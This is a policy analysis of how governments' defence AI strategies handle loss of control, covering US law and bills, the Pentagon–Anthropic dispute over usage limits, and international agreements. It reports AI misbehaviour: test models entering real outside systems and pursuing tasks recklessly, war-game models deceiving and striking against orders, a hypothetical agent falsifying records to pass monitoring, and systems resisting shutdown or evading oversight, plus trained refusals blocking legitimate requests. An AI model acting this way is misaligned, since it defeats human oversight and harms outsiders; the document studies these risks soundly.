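Most governments that publish defence AI strategies write about losing control of a weapon, and some also warn that people may trust machines too much. These governments write very little about a capable AI system pursuing aims its users did not set. That danger appears mainly in civilian policy and, in the United States, in defence laws and bills. The omission was easier to justify when military AI mostly sorted images than it is now that armed forces are adopting AI agents.

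### Three kinds of control risk

Governments offer "human control" as the answer to three different problems:

- **Errant weapons.** A weapon acts outside its operator's intent. For example, a drone sent to attack radar vehicles in one valley follows a similar vehicle into the next.
- **Uncritical approval.** A person accepts a machine's advice without really judging it. An officer with forty recommended targets and ten minutes may simply approve all forty.
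- **Unintended aims.** A capable general system pursues something nobody asked for. For example, a staff officer tells an agent to keep deliveries on schedule, and the agent edits the records of late ones.

An off switch may stop the drone, but it doesn't help an officer who sees nothing wrong with the advice. Checking the advice against other information would help, but it may not expose an agent that has edited that information too.

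| Risk | Where defence texts cover it | Usual remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Errant weapons | United States, Britain, NATO, Japan, China, Russia | Testing, limits on area and time, an off switch |
| Uncritical approval | Mainly Britain and Japan | Training, comparison with other information |
| Unintended aims | Indirectly in Trump's June 2026 memorandum, more directly in US defence law and bills | Research, human override, a committee |

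### Errant weapons

Weapons that go astray get the most attention, probably because armed forces worried about hitting the wrong target long before AI. The UK Ministry of Defence is unusually frank about this in JSP 936, which accepts that the overall activity of an autonomous system may be predictable while "individual actions may not be", and that a system that learns may change its own behaviour without human help. If nobody can predict each action, limits on where and how long a weapon operates are a better safeguard than asking someone to monitor every action.

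Congress has also made it harder to relax the American rules quietly. Under the defence law for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the notice must give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, but the Pentagon need not send an update if the waiver runs longer.

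When officials write about losing control of AI, they often mean losing it to other people. The first version of Directive 3000.09, from 2012, told designers to guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". In the White House memorandum of June 2026, Trump similarly wants to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or change it without the government's approval. A hacked drone could kill the soldiers who launched it. Encryption and contract terms help keep outsiders away from a system, but they don't control what the system does by itself.

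### Uncritical approval

British officials warn that "credibly incorrect outputs from generative AI" may mislead operators into making poor decisions. They say that if a system gives advice, the project team should identify other sources of information and where they came from, to see how much the AI influences the operator. Japan's ministry asks staff to make similar comparisons and promises training to discourage too much trust in AI. Trump gave American officials 120 days to develop a curriculum that covers AI's limitations as well as its capabilities.

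The British approach is probably the strongest of these because it gives the operator a second source to check the advice against, whereas training alone relies on a tired officer being more suspicious. But the second source has to be independent. If the same model summarised the radar data and recommended the target, one mistake may appear in both. This could become common as ministries build many tools on the same few commercial models.

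Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for the Department of War doesn't mention the risk of people trusting AI too much. One of its measures of success is how much people use each system, and use could rise if officers stopped checking the system's advice.

### Unintended aims in American strategy

Hegseth doesn't mention losing control of AI either. His phrase "imperfect alignment" may come close, though he may have meant agreement among offices. Yet two of his seven leading projects are to build AI agents, one for battle management and the other for office work. The office project, Enterprise Agents, aims at "rapid and secure AI agent development and deployment".

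Trump comes closer in his June memorandum, where he requires AI to be steerable and controllable and tells agencies to prioritise research on both. He defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definition is sensible, but it assumes that the monitoring works. For example, an agent that edits delivery records would seem to be working properly to anyone who relied on those records.

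His definition of incident response has a similar gap. It covers "performance degradation" and lost or leaked data, whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack. If an agent does the wrong task well, its performance hasn't degraded, so officials could reasonably decide that no incident has occurred.

Trump also wants the revised Directive 3000.09 to ensure the adoption of "AI systems that respect the chain of command". He probably meant that nobody outside the chain of command should overrule a commander, since he defines the chain as a succession of individuals. Read literally, the phrase would require the AI itself to obey orders, and would be the closest thing to a rule on unintended aims in any of the strategies compared here.

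Commentators disagree about whether the June memorandum is cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same month as signs of a more cautious stance. On control, Klare's view better fits the change from January to June, because Hegseth had asked for none of these qualities in January. But Trump doesn't specify how controllable a system must be, or who may reject one that falls short.

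Defence texts from outside the United States contain less about losing control of AI. The Japanese ministry expects agents to work under delegated authority, but its safeguards depend on people still being able to stop the system. Chinese diplomats want to prevent weapons from taking unauthorised actions, but this aim does not cover planning software. India's evaluation criteria have no heading for control.

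### What has Congress required?

The clearest exception is U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets policy for the Pentagon. Section 1535 required the secretary of defense to set up a senior committee by 1 April 2026 to prepare for AI "more advanced than any existing" system. Such AI includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

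The committee must write a policy for evaluating and governing such systems. It must also propose guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making", though only "to the extent practical", and assess whether people can "override artificial intelligence through technical, policy, or other operational controls". Congress therefore asks whether commanders could overrule an advanced system, but doesn't mention that the system might resist. Two of the committee's six duties concern what adversaries might do with advanced AI.

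Congress gave seats to the services' second-ranking officers, the comptroller, the head of the AI office and several under secretaries, including Emil Michael, the under secretary for research. This guarantees a place for the officials who buy AI and spread it through the department. Congress didn't name the director of operational testing, whose office is responsible for finding faults, so that office will have a seat only if the secretary adds it.

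As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed. The Pentagon has no duty to announce it, so it may have been meeting quietly. But Congress gave it no staff or budget, and it may meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. The report's unclassified part must be public, so outsiders may soon be able to see whether senior officers take unintended aims seriously. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027. Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the committee in March and suggested competition with China as the focus.

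Lawfare notes that many of the AI provisions in U.S. Congress' FY2026 NDAA concern present systems. *Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, for example, requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by 2028. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, a model released in January 2026 could have reached troops the next month, almost two years before that deadline. Basumallik and colleagues add that a "major" system needs at least 500 users a year and that research systems don't count. The number of users is a reasonable way to limit paperwork but a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do, since a powerful agent used by forty war planners would fall below the threshold.

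### Proposals for fiscal year 2027

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the act by mid-October. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put robust limits in the final text.

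The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, contains three relevant provisions. One would make Hegseth's 30-day target an objective in law while keeping existing test requirements. Another would fill a large gap in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, by extending it to software that recommends targets. It also calls for "realistic and combat-effective" ways to override that software.

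The third creates a central programme for reporting AI incidents. It may be the most useful against unintended aims, because people can report that a system went beyond its limits without having to prove what it was "trying" to do. The programme covers near misses and any system that "operates outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails". If an incident calls for a response across the department, officials must confirm that the fixes are in place before anyone continues to use the system. Staff and contractors who report in good faith are protected from retaliation.

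The bluntest proposal is *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, in which one member of Congress, Foushee (2026), asked for a review of "loss of control, including artificial intelligence systems that resist shutdown or evade oversight". She also proposed four bans, two of which cover AI systems that people might be unable to control. Under the narrower of these two, the secretary of defense would write criteria and a testing protocol, and the department could not buy or use any system he found to pose an unacceptable risk to human control. Developers could respond before a decision, and officials would reassess each decision at least every two years.

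Her broader ban applies, without such a finding, to any advanced system that could, through foreseeable use or modification, resist shutdown, materially deceive its overseers or copy itself without permission. A system counts as advanced if training it took more than 10²³ computing operations, a level that OpenAI's GPT-3 passed in 2020. Researchers have seen many newer models deceive people in tests, so the ban might cover nearly every model the Pentagon wants. The narrower version is more practical, but it leaves the decision to an official who would also be responsible for spreading AI quickly.

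Other proposals treat AGI mainly as something a rival might have. With Honor (2026) lists early submissions for the Senate bill, one of which would add China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's yearly report on the Chinese military. Another would task the Pentagon's AI chief with addressing threats from AGI. The Senate committee itself approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026). Basumallik and colleagues describe the Senate's weapons rules as much more detailed than the House's, but the rules keep the familiar standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which was written for weapons.

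### Civilian texts in China and Britain

China's most direct official warning about losing control of AI is in a civilian document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese cybersecurity specialists published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework warns that future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and compete with people for control. Its guiding principles include preventing loss of control, and it calls for people to keep the final decision.

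The framework also uses 失控, the Chinese term for "loss of control", for AI that spreads knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That danger comes from people misusing AI, so counting how often the term appears would overstate the concern about AI's own behaviour. The framework is guidance for civilian developers and users and doesn't bind the PLA. Some Chinese officials evidently take the risk of AI developing unintended aims seriously, but China's published military texts don't repeat their warning.

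Britain has a similar division between civilian and defence documents. The civilian *National AI Strategy* of 2021 says the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, studies whether advanced models could escape human control. The government renamed the institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security" to emphasise threats to national security. On the defence side, JSP 936 says that trusting AI doesn't mean "an abdication of all of our control", by which it means people giving up control rather than an AI system taking it.

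British defence leaders plan to evaluate models with the institute, which could bring its findings into military decisions, depending on what the evaluators look for. For example, testing how well a model reads radar images won't show whether it ignores an instruction to stop.

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, every state compared here except Russia recognised possible harm from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Defence ministries may give this risk little attention partly because of what their officials expect from advanced AI. Amadori and colleagues describe three schools of thought. The "dominance doctrine" is that whoever builds the most powerful AI can control it. The "replacement doctrine" is that AI will take over much human work without overturning the existing order. The "extinction doctrine" is the only one in which people lose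 control, so a ministry that holds either of the other views has little reason to plan for it. Division of labour may explain as much, since governments usually give new technical risks to a science ministry first.

### Why do AI agents make the gap more serious?

An AI agent can act on its own mistake, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until someone follows it. If an agent takes two steps a second and its supervisor checks the screen every five minutes, it can take 600 steps before anyone notices a problem. The supervisor can then stop it, but may not be able to undo what it has done.

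The House subcommittee's draft shows how little lawmakers ask about losing control of AI. They support Project Thunderforge, which uses AI agents for military planning, and want an evaluation by March 2027. It should cover the speed and quality of planning, the discovery of "non-obvious strategies", the agents' ability to change simulated plans directly, and the project's expansion. None of these items covers whether the agents did anything nobody had requested. The lawmakers also want AI, including agents, that works where an enemy has cut communications, which means a supervisor elsewhere could not stop such an agent.

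Events in 2026 gave defence planners better evidence about losing control of AI. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned and found no attempt to conceal it. Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

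These incidents are a mild form of unintended aims. People made the first mistake by leaving a connection open, and the models then carried out their assigned task in places where nobody wanted them to. The incidents show that an ordinary setup error can remove the barrier between a test and the outside world, and that a model may not stop when it encounters signs of this. They don't show that the models were seeking power or hiding a plan.

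Armed forces should find that worrying, because they run simulations constantly. Another of Hegseth's projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up simulation and create "feedback loops" with operations. An agent that has spent months in exercises might treat a real network as part of an exercise. The incidents also weaken the case for relying on test scores. Thirty thousand test cases without an error are strong evidence only if the system behaves the same way in the field, which may not be true of a model that acts differently when it treats its situation as simulated.

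Simulated crises provide similar but weaker evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two sets of experiments in which language models made decisions for a country. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, Xu and colleagues found cases of deception and of nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, which better reasoning did not prevent. All these models are now old, and they may have behaved as if they were playing a game. Human control of nuclear weapons would block the worst of these outcomes, but supply databases and radar networks have no comparable protection.

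### Should defence strategies leave this to researchers?

Many critics of military AI would not want ministries to write more about unintended aims. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" groups use speculative "existential" risks and talk of an arms race to replace proven safety engineering with vaguer methods. In engineering, a safe system is one that doesn't harm its surroundings, but in AI, they write, "safety" has become confused with alignment and with what a model can do. A ministry could then judge a model safe because it is well aligned, without checking how often it mistakes an ambulance for an army truck.

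This objection is partly practical. The Pentagon's responsible AI division is short of staff, and work on hypothetical superintelligence takes their time away from a targeting program already in service. Research bodies also have specialists whom a defence ministry would struggle to hire, and a strategy revised every few years is a poor place for predictions about AI.

Fujimoto and Benz accept part of this. They think that AI researchers' focus on superintelligence may leave immediate military dangers without an adequate answer. But they conclude that present safety methods cannot guarantee that the most advanced models will be reliable in military use, so they don't think ministries can simply go back to older methods.

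The objection is convincing for AI that copies itself and competes with humanity, which a defence strategy can reasonably leave to others for now. It is much weaker for agents that exceed their task, which has already happened. An agent that enters a stranger's computer system harms its surroundings, so this is a safety failure even by the engineers' definition. The first precautions are ordinary engineering and don't require officials to decide whether AI will ever seek power. A ministry can give an agent only the access its task requires, keep the activity log where the agent can't edit it, and check that the stop command works while the agent is busy.

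Leaving the problem to researchers also works only if someone is required to act on their findings. If the AI Security Institute discovered that a model ignores a stop command, the defence ministry would still have to keep that model off its networks.

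## Can AI suppliers set limits on military use?

A company that doubts its model is reliable enough for a task can refuse to supply it for that task. This could check hasty use, separately from a ministry's own tests. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to stop accepting such limits, and in March he moved to shut out Anthropic, which had insisted on two.

### How a limit works

A company can set limits through the contract, the model's training, or separate software that monitors the model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes all three for Anthropic's model Claude and for Claude Gov, the version for national security customers.

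A limit in a contract is only a promise by the customer. Suppose the contract forbids mass surveillance and an analyst asks Claude Gov to search millions of Americans' messages. The contract doesn't stop the analyst, and Anthropic can't see the prompts the military sends. The company would have to learn of the breach some other way and then complain or go to court.

Training changes how the model itself responds, so a trained refusal works even on a classified network, but it is imprecise. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. An army routinely asks about weapons, so it would probably get many more refusals.

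Safeguards are separate programs that check what users ask for. They can sometimes intervene in the commercial version of Claude, but in Claude Gov the monitor can only record a risk score, which Anthropic can't see.

Anthropic's two limits on the military were purely contractual, because the company can't switch off or alter a model once it is running on a military system. It can change the model's behaviour only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before use.

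### The "any lawful use" clause

In his January memorandum, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The Department of War makes no exception for uses in which a supplier considers its model unreliable.

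The clause settles who decides which uses are permitted, but it doesn't ensure that the model works. A planning tool that miscalculates a convoy's fuel one time in five is still lawful. Normally the department's testers would catch that error, but if the Barrier Removal Board waived the test, the project would lose that check as well as the supplier's limits.

Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's advice to contractors, predicts that the clause will conflict with common commercial guardrails and acceptable-use policies. It suggests companies may have to consider separate military products. Separate products would avoid many needless refusals, but experience with millions of civilian users would then be weaker evidence about the military version.

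The Pentagon's procurement guidance of 20 October 2026 concerns limits on the models themselves rather than on their military use. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates for enforcing Trump's rules that language models be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Suppliers must document that their models comply, and buyers may adapt the templates' wording to the risk of each purchase. Harper doesn't mention the "any lawful use" clause.

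The guidance could still help safety a little. Trump's rules require a model to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and an officer who sees that uncertainty is less likely to approve a bad recommendation. The rules also forbid developers from deliberately building in "partisan or ideological judgments". Officials might say this covers a model trained to refuse surveillance work, though a developer could reply that the refusal reflects known errors.

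### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military use allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". While those terms were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

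In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

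Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

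The wider ban threatened Anthropic much more than losing the contract did. The company could have given up the contract's $200 million over two years, but it estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who also runs the waiver board, gave the department's reasons in a memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, that it wanted a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked the executive's question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the department before the ban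 that the company did not object to that use.

### Why did two courts disagree?

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
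| Main reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Ruling | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She noted that Michael had emailed the company the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal, which he was unlikely to have sought with a company he suspected of sabotage. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

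The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to pause the other designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

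Anthropic replied that it has no remote off switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions. Both points are true of every AI developer. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. On the majority's reading, any supplier whose training makes a model refuse a lawful task might qualify as a supply chain risk.

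Hegseth's 30-day update rule adds to the risk, because a supplier could change a model's behaviour with each new version, by accident or on purpose. Longer tests would protect the department in both cases, without requiring it to judge the supplier's motives.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive acts, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. At an earlier stage of the case, the Foundation for American Innovation took a middle position in its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. It argued that Congress did not want designation to be a first resort, but asked the judges to preserve the Pentagon's lawful power to exclude suppliers.

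Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, but it can't force its contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

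### What did OpenAI accept?

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at about the time the department broke with Anthropic. Anthropic's limits were contractual, while OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was criticising a competitor on the day his own company lost its government business, so his description is weak evidence about how well the layer works.

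A contract can permit "any lawful use" while a safety layer in the software still refuses some of those uses. Whether the layer limits anything depends on who runs it, whether it can block requests, and whether the Pentagon can turn it off. A layer that only records scores, like the monitor in Claude Gov, doesn't restrict the military. If the layer can block requests, it restricts the military more than Anthropic's contract did and comes closer to what Katsas feared, a model that stops working in the middle of an operation. In that case, unless the Pentagon controls the layer, it would have had more reason to worry about OpenAI's limits than about Anthropic's.

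### Who should decide?

Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but voters don't elect the executives of software companies. If suppliers could choose which lawful operations to support, a country's defence would depend partly on the opinions of a few of these executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more practically that a critical supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

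Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025 is the best evidence for this concern. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Nobody can wait for a company's answer during a missile attack. Fixed limits don't have this problem, because a commander who knows before a war that Claude may not control autonomous weapons can use something else.

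The argument for letting suppliers set limits is that a lawful use of AI may still be unreliable. Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum error rate, so an autonomous weapon could pass its legal review and still make more mistakes than its developer thinks safe. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". A developer has often seen failures that a customer hasn't. However, the developer has a reputation to protect, and it knows much less than the customer about the battlefield and how often soldiers make the same mistakes without AI.

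Anthropic's two conditions should be resolved in different ways. The weapons condition rests largely on a factual claim, which the Pentagon could settle by agreeing on a pass mark and testing Claude against it. The surveillance condition is mostly about what the law ought to forbid. Amodei may be right that the law is out of date, but Congress is better placed to fix it, because a company's terms bind only its own customers and the government can buy another model.

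A contract could also allow "any lawful use" but require the AI supplier to disclose every serious weakness it knows of. Similarly, American doctors may prescribe a medicine for a purpose its label doesn't cover, but the manufacturer still has to state what it tested. An official who used an AI system beyond its tested uses would have to sign for the decision. This would leave the choice with the government and make warnings harder to ignore.

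Anthropic faced the loss of billions of dollars after calling its own model unfit for a task. That punishment gives other suppliers a strong reason to keep quiet about similar doubts, and so makes such warnings less likely. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the measures could "chill open deliberation" among the people who understand the technology best. The Pentagon needs what those people know, especially while its own test staff is shrinking.

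### France, Japan and dependence on suppliers

Other governments worry more about who controls the technology than about what a supplier's terms forbid. AFP's *Defence, AI, high tech* (2026) describes the dilemma of entrusting part of an army's future to private companies at the risk of weakening sovereignty. French ministers have responded by backing domestic AI, and Japan's government is considering domestic AI for its command system.

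The American dispute gives US allies a new reason to worry. Hegseth's order to contractors, suppliers and partners had no exception for foreign companies. Taken literally, it would have made a French or Japanese firm that sells parts to the US military give up Claude even in its work for its own government. Lin blocked the order, but an ally can't count on an American court to protect its access to software every time.

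Buying from a domestic supplier reduces this danger but does not settle who sets the limits. A French company can also write terms of use and train its model to refuse requests, but the French government can deal with that company under French law.

Hegseth prefers to make suppliers replaceable. His memorandum requires modular systems, so that another company's model can replace the current one "at commercial velocity". This costs less than building a national industry and gives the buyer more bargaining power. But the department allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, and each replacement needs its own tests, because one model's ability to read a radar picture is weak evidence that the next model can. A ministry can reduce its dependence on one company faster by skipping those tests, but it will then be using a model it knows less about.

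## Which agreements on military AI have these states joined or refused?

Since 2023 governments have issued a declaration, three summit documents and several UN resolutions on military AI. None is legally binding, and none gives states a way to verify that others are complying. The United States started or supported most of them until 2024, but has refused or skipped almost all of them since. Russia has opposed most of them throughout. China supports some and avoids others. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea have joined the most.

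### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. A year later 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but India, China and Russia had not.

The declaration makes the most specific commitments on testing of any international text covered here. Endorsing states agree that they should put military AI through "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" for its defined uses, throughout its life. If a system keeps learning or receives updates, they should check that its critical safety features still work. They should also be able to detect and respond to unintended behaviour, for example by switching the system off. These commitments cover both weapons and software that advises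 commanders, so they apply to more systems than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

The declaration's phrase "unintended behaviour" could describe a drone that strays into the wrong valley or an AI agent that edits delivery records. The declaration is therefore one of the few military texts a government could use to raise the problem of AI systems with unintended aims, although its drafters probably had simpler faults in mind.

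Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate" information about how they carry out the measures. Each state decides what is appropriate, and its allies have no right to see test results.

The United States does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement of the declaration. But as with NATO's principles, it could waive tests and still claim to comply, in this case because the word "appropriate" allows for urgency. American officials wrote the declaration, so other governments may feel free to read it as loosely as the United States does.

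### Three summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, backed a short "call to action". They recognised that adopting AI too slowly could put a country at a military disadvantage and that adopting it without enough testing could cause unintended harm, but they didn't say which danger should count for more. The hosts had not invited Russia, and India attended but did not sign.

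South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024. About 60 governments, again including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" that was more specific about risk assessment and testing. They also agreed that people should keep control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the blueprint, and neither did India.

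Support fell sharply at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states attending backed the final document. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea were among them, but the United States and China were not. The signers accepted 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows.

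Reuters reported from the summit that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign. That is plausible, because signing would require little of them, and none of the 20 principles obliges a ministry to delay a weapon. The refusals are therefore weak evidence that 50 governments object to testing, and may only show that few governments wanted to commit themselves publicly while the United States stayed out.

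Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister at the time, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". Each player there does better by not holding back, whatever the other does, but both do better if both hold back than if neither does. A voluntary document doesn't change those incentives, but it can help governments that want to hold back for their own reasons.

### How did these states vote at the United Nations?

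UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations and don't oblige states to change their weapons or their test rules. But they are useful evidence of states' positions, because nearly every government votes publicly on the same text.

| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
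| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
| Military AI, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | For | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against |

The UN General Assembly resolution of December 2023 was the first on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), which wants a treaty to ban and regulate them. India voted against the resolution, but the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* does not list it among the states that opposed or abstained in December 2025. China abstained from votes on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to *163 states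 support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

The United States changed its position between 2024 and 2025. Explaining its vote on military AI, the US delegation said it feared a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under "centralized control" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

The United States reacted strongly to a mild resolution, which encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and set up a three-day meeting in Geneva. The resolution required no tests, limited no weapons and gave the UN no power over anyone's software. The US delegation evidently objected to where such meetings might lead. By refusing at this early stage, the United States also lost some chance to influence what other governments propose. China neither opposed the resolution nor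 abstained, so it can present itself as cooperative more easily than the United States can.

The meeting took place on 15–17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that experts briefed the participants on systems such as Maven and software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Many participants worried that such tools leave less time for informed human judgment and raise the risk of unintended escalation. These concerns relate more closely to the everyday uses of military AI than the talks on autonomous weapons do.

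Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information, but didn't agree on any option. Klare described Russia's representative as "adamantly opposed" to binding measures, but most participants thought more meetings would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments prepare follow-up steps for the General Assembly that autumn.

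### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Lima statement was progress from the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva six months earlier, which produced no joint text.

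The Lima statement is still a narrow promise, because it requires only that a person make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an early-warning program wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles and a president, with ten minutes to decide, orders a strike in return. The country would have kept its promise even though a false alarm had started a nuclear war. The Seoul blueprint would have covered this case because it includes actions that "inform" the decision. China had declined to endorse that wording two months before Lima, and the narrower scope may be part of the reason Xi could accept the later statement.

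The Lima statement is not a treaty, and the two presidents did not mention testing or set up any way to check compliance. Biden left office two months later, so the American commitment depends on whether his successor honours it.

The General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025, demanding "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. These systems carry warnings and reports as well as launch orders. Klare notes that many experts fear false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch, a danger that human control of the final decision alone does not remove.

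The United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel voted against the resolution. China, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India did not vote against it, though 44 states abstained.

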